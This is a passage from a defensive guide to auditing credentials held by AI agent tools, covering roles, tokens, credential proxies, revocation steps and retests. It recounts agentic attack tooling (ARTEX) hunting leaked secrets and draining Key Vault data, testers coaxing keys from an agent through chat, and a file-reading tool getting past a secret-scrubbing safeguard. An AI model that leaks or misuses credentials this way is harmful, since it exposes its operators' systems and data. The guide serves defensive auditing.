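The document converter needs no cloud role, but another program on its machine might. The role may have the right to delete backups because a nightly job there clears out old ones. Detaching the role from the machine would then stop that job, perhaps without anyone noticing until the storage fills up. Moving the converter to a machine without a role avoids the problem but adds a machine to maintain.

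If a tool does need a role, its owner can narrow it to the rights in use and keep a list of the removed ones, so that somebody can restore them quickly when the December accounts fail. Some rights give more access than they appear to. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists starting new cloud machines with more powerful roles among the techniques of recent attackers. A role that can start machines and attach roles to them may therefore give as much access as the strongest role it can attach.

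Removing a role leaves inherited environment variables, cached logins and cluster tokens in place. On Amazon's cloud, temporary credentials that the machine has already collected also keep working until they expire, unless an administrator revokes the role's active sessions.

### Short-lived and per-user tokens

Replacing a shared static key with short-lived tokens limits how long a stolen token works. Per-user tokens limit each caller to their own permissions. Obtaining either kind of token requires another credential.

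A guide from the data company Snowflake illustrates the exchange. By default, Snowflake's connection to code repositories uses a shared, stored access token. The alternative lets each user log in individually, and Snowflake advertises it as having "no secrets to rotate per user". Setting it up requires administrative rights in both Snowflake and Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, and creates a client secret, a password for the application itself, which somebody has to store and renew. A thief could do less with this secret than with the shared token, as long as nobody has given the application rights of its own.

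Per-user login also fails when there is no user, as in an overnight job. *Authentication Deep Dive for API Plugins in Declarative Agents* (Levert, 2026) recommends OAuth where a company system must identify the user, and lists API keys as an option for calls between services. If an overnight job has to keep a key, it should at least have its own account with only the rights it needs.

Microsoft advises companies to use managed identities where a service supports them, according to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026). The cloud platform gives the application its tokens, so developers store no key in the code. But on a virtual machine, those tokens come from the metadata service, which makes the managed identity an ambient credential. After replacing a configured key with a managed identity, the auditor should therefore check what every URL fetcher on that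 machine can reach.

### A proxy that holds the keys

An agent that uses a credential proxy never holds the key, so it can't reveal the key. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request to the one system it is meant for. This would have stopped NVIDIA's testers from coaxing those keys out of an agent through the chat, but they could still have used the keys by getting the agent to send harmful requests through the proxy.

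The proxy also collects many keys in one place, which makes it a valuable target. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the older tiers of Azure API Management, a gateway service, after attacks on Norwegian energy companies. KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA's Exploited List* stresses that the fix does not invalidate stolen credentials, so customers still have to replace the secrets they had stored there. If the proxy goes down, every tool behind it also stops working.

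A repair plan that calls for a proxy needs to specify whether the agent or the proxy will hold the secrets, because products differ. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes an open-source program in which the agent holds the secrets and the proxy has only network access. The proxy searches outgoing traffic for 48 kinds of credential and blocks anything it can't scan, such as oversized messages. This can catch a leak, but it also blocks some legitimate requests. It works only if other settings prevent the agent from reaching the network directly, and the agent can still read the keys.

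### Five minutes from search to data collection

The controls described so far reduce future exposure. An intrusion that Microsoft reported on 5 November 2026 illustrates why a credential that has already leaked needs a faster response.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX, an open-source framework that directs AI agents to probe systems for weaknesses. The attackers searched GitHub for OAuth application secrets, and their agents then used the applications' permissions inside the affected organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, written by GitGuardian, recounts the fastest part of the attack, in which an agent found a client secret and logged in to Entra ID. Five minutes after its search began, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords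 and keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong API version, but it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming its readers, but the timing comes from Microsoft and describes a single case, which Infobae rightly warns is not an average. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* adds that Microsoft attributes this case to agentic software in general, whereas GitGuardian's article links it to ARTEX. The lesson about timing is the same whichever attribution is correct.

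The five minutes began with the search, and the secret could have been public for much longer. A company therefore can't assume it has five minutes after a leak, because it may have more or less time. If it waits for a weekly change window, the average delay is three and a half days, about a thousand times as long as this agent needed.

Revoking the key late is still worthwhile. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Revoking the key after an hour would have been too late to protect the Key Vault data but might have prevented a takeover like those. People can sometimes revoke a key within an hour, but doing it within five minutes requires automation. Automatic revocation can cause an outage after a false alarm, so it is best suited to working keys found in public, which the company has to replace anyway.

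Deleting a file that contains a credential doesn't help much, because the credential stays in the repository's history. GitGuardian had an ARTEX build examine a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of them, including a key that was deleted one commit after it was added.

### The order of work after an exposure

Suppose that the password in `INVOICE_DB_URL` turns up in a public repository. The work goes in this order:

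1. **Contain.** A database administrator removes the account's writing rights and restricts its logins to `fin-app-02`. This takes minutes and doesn't interrupt the invoice tool, which only reads.
2. **Replace.** The administrator creates a new account that can read only `invoices` and `customers`, and gives it to the tool server. The fingerprints in the inventory show which other tools need a replacement.
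3. **Revoke.** The administrator disables the old account and ends its open connections.
4. **Check use.** The auditor searches the database's logs back to the day the password first became public, which may be long before anyone noticed.
5. **Retest.** The auditor confirms that the old password fails and that the tool works with the new account.

Replacement comes before revocation to avoid an outage. If the logs show that a stranger is using the password now, the administrator should revoke it immediately and accept the outage. In PostgreSQL, disabling an account doesn't disconnect anyone already logged in, so the third step needs two commands:

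```sql
ALTER ROLE reporting_readonly NOLOGIN;
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
WHERE usename = 'reporting_readonly';
```

OAuth has a similar gap. Deleting a client secret prevents new logins, but an access token the attacker already holds may still work until it expires.

*FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, passes on advice to save login records before revoking credentials, but without delaying containment. The issuer keeps most of the useful records after revocation, so saving them shouldn't take long. The exception is evidence that a restart would erase, such as a container's temporary files.

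An auditor checking how a leaked credential was used needs to look for anything created with it, as well as anything read. The FBI describes attackers adding their own credentials to existing OAuth applications. These credentials keep working after the company replaces the leaked one, so the auditor has to list every credential on the account, along with any new accounts and role assignments.

The auditor also has to check the secrets that the account could read. Attackers collected more credentials in 52.2% of intrusions that began with a valid account, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026). Microsoft describes Key Vault log fields that identify who made a request, which secret it concerned and whether it succeeded. Each secret that the exposed account read goes through the same five steps. If there are no logs for the period, the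 auditor should assume that an attacker read everything the account could access.

### Closing a finding by repeating the test

A finding should stay open until the system passes the test it failed. A version number identifies the installed release, but the finding also depends on the running system's settings and network. A fix can be incomplete, as Grafana's first destination fix was, and an upgrade may have missed a copy of the software. According to IT-Administrator's *Ungepatchte Schwachstellen*, Microsoft's red team judges a patch by how quickly it reaches every system.

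For `support-mcp`, the retest sends `read_page` to the page that redirects to the internal canary. The finding is closed if the public canary records the first request and the internal one records nothing. If neither canary records a request, the tool may be broken, so the finding stays open.

A few rules make the result trustworthy:

- The retest uses the same request, from the same place on the network, as the test that failed.
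- It runs on the live system after a restart, because a firewall rule that somebody typed in by hand may not survive one.
- A control request succeeds.
- Somebody other than the person who made the repair runs it.

The auditor should also try other ways to get the same result. Microsoft found that a GitHub version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, removed secrets from the environment of commands it ran. The agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could read the same secrets from `/proc/self/environ`. A retest that only ran a command would have passed. Anthropic has since mitigated the problem.

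Sometimes the owner decides to leave a finding uncorrected because the repair would break too much. The record should then list the finding as "accepted", with the owner's name, the reason and a date for reviewing the decision.

### Changes that call for a new audit

A passed test can stop being valid when the system around the tool changes. Such changes should trigger new tests of the affected tools, even if the next full audit is months away.

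| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or skill | The inventory is complete | All tests of that tool, and the score of every agent that receives it |
| Changed transport, such as stdio to HTTP, or a new tunnel | Only the known client can call the server | Incoming tests from the internet, the staff network and a neighbouring workload |
| New role, or new rights for an old one | The tool can't obtain a powerful credential | The effective permissions and the metadata check |
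| Upgrade of the server, its dependencies or its container | Login checks and address filters work as before | Incoming and outgoing tests, including every retest that closed a finding |
| New firewall rule, VPN, subnet or IPv6 route | Blocked connections are still blocked | Incoming and outgoing tests |

The person who makes such a change may not know that it affects an agent tool. An administrator who attaches a role to a machine for a backup job, for example, won't think to tell the owner of the document converter that runs on the same machine. The trigger for a repeat audit should therefore come from a system that records the change, such as the cloud account's log or the repository that holds the container definitions. Detecting upgrades requires comparing the installed packages, because some launchers replace a server's dependencies without changing its version number.

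### Scheduled and continuous checks

A scheduled scan can easily miss short-lived servers, and some of the servers that disappeared between Padilla's scans may have been short-lived. If a server runs for *d* days and scans run every *T* days, the chance that a scan catches it is *d*/*T*, as long as *d* is smaller than *T* and the server's start time is unrelated to the schedule. Scanning every 30 days gives a 10% chance of catching a server that runs for three days, and scanning weekly gives a 43% chance. A daily scan will always catch that server, but it has only a 0.7% chance of catching a tool that runs for ten minutes in a build pipeline.

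For the build job, checking the pipeline's definition whenever somebody changes it and having the pipeline run one canary test from inside the job is better than scanning more often. Continuous checks can also detect new listening ports, new roles and new MCP configuration files. Some of these checks need only a saved query. *A365 AI Agents*, for example, documents one that finds agents with credentials written directly into their tools.

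Somebody has to read the alerts from continuous checks, and a checker that can read every configuration file and call every tool needs powerful credentials, so it belongs in the inventory too. Continuous checks also find only what they have been set up to look for, whereas auditors doing a scheduled audit can ask an issuer about effective permissions again or search the machines of ten people picked at random. A company with few tools might reasonably begin with a full audit every six months and alerts for new ports and roles, then adjust the interval based on how much each audit finds.

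### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who wasn't there needs evidence that would have been hard to produce without doing the tests:

- the inventory, with the places where the auditor found each tool and an estimate of how many are missing;
- the issuer's own output on effective permissions, for credentials that the reviewer picks;
- the predictions, with proof that they are older than the results;
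- the requests and replies, including the controls, with the source address that the receiving machine saw;
- the canary logs, whose paths should match the tests;
- the failed test and the passed retest for every closed finding;
- for every exposed credential, the times of exposure, containment and revocation, and the period that the log search covered;
- the accepted findings, with names and dates;
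- a list of changes since the audit, and the tests that followed them.

None of this should contain a working secret, since fingerprints are enough to match the records. Logs are stronger evidence if nobody could have edited them afterwards. Pipelock, for instance, links each log entry to the one before it with a hash, so later changes can be detected. Such a log still can't show traffic that bypassed the proxy.

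The reviewer should then repeat a few tests, including one on a tool with no findings. Half a day is probably enough for five tools. If the results differ, the reviewer should check for changes since the audit before blaming the auditor.

Some patterns suggest that an audit took place only on paper:

- The granted scope and the effective permission are identical for every credential.
- The inventory contains no tool without a key, so it probably came from a register of secrets.
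- Every prediction came true, and no result is "undecided".
- All the tests came from one machine, or the report gives no source addresses.
- The evidence for closed findings consists of version numbers, vendor documents or screenshots of settings.
- The owners are departments instead of people.

A company with three simple tools might legitimately match one or two of these. The quickest way to settle a doubt is to pick a test from the report and ask the auditor for its canary record. An auditor who ran the test can find the record in a couple of minutes.
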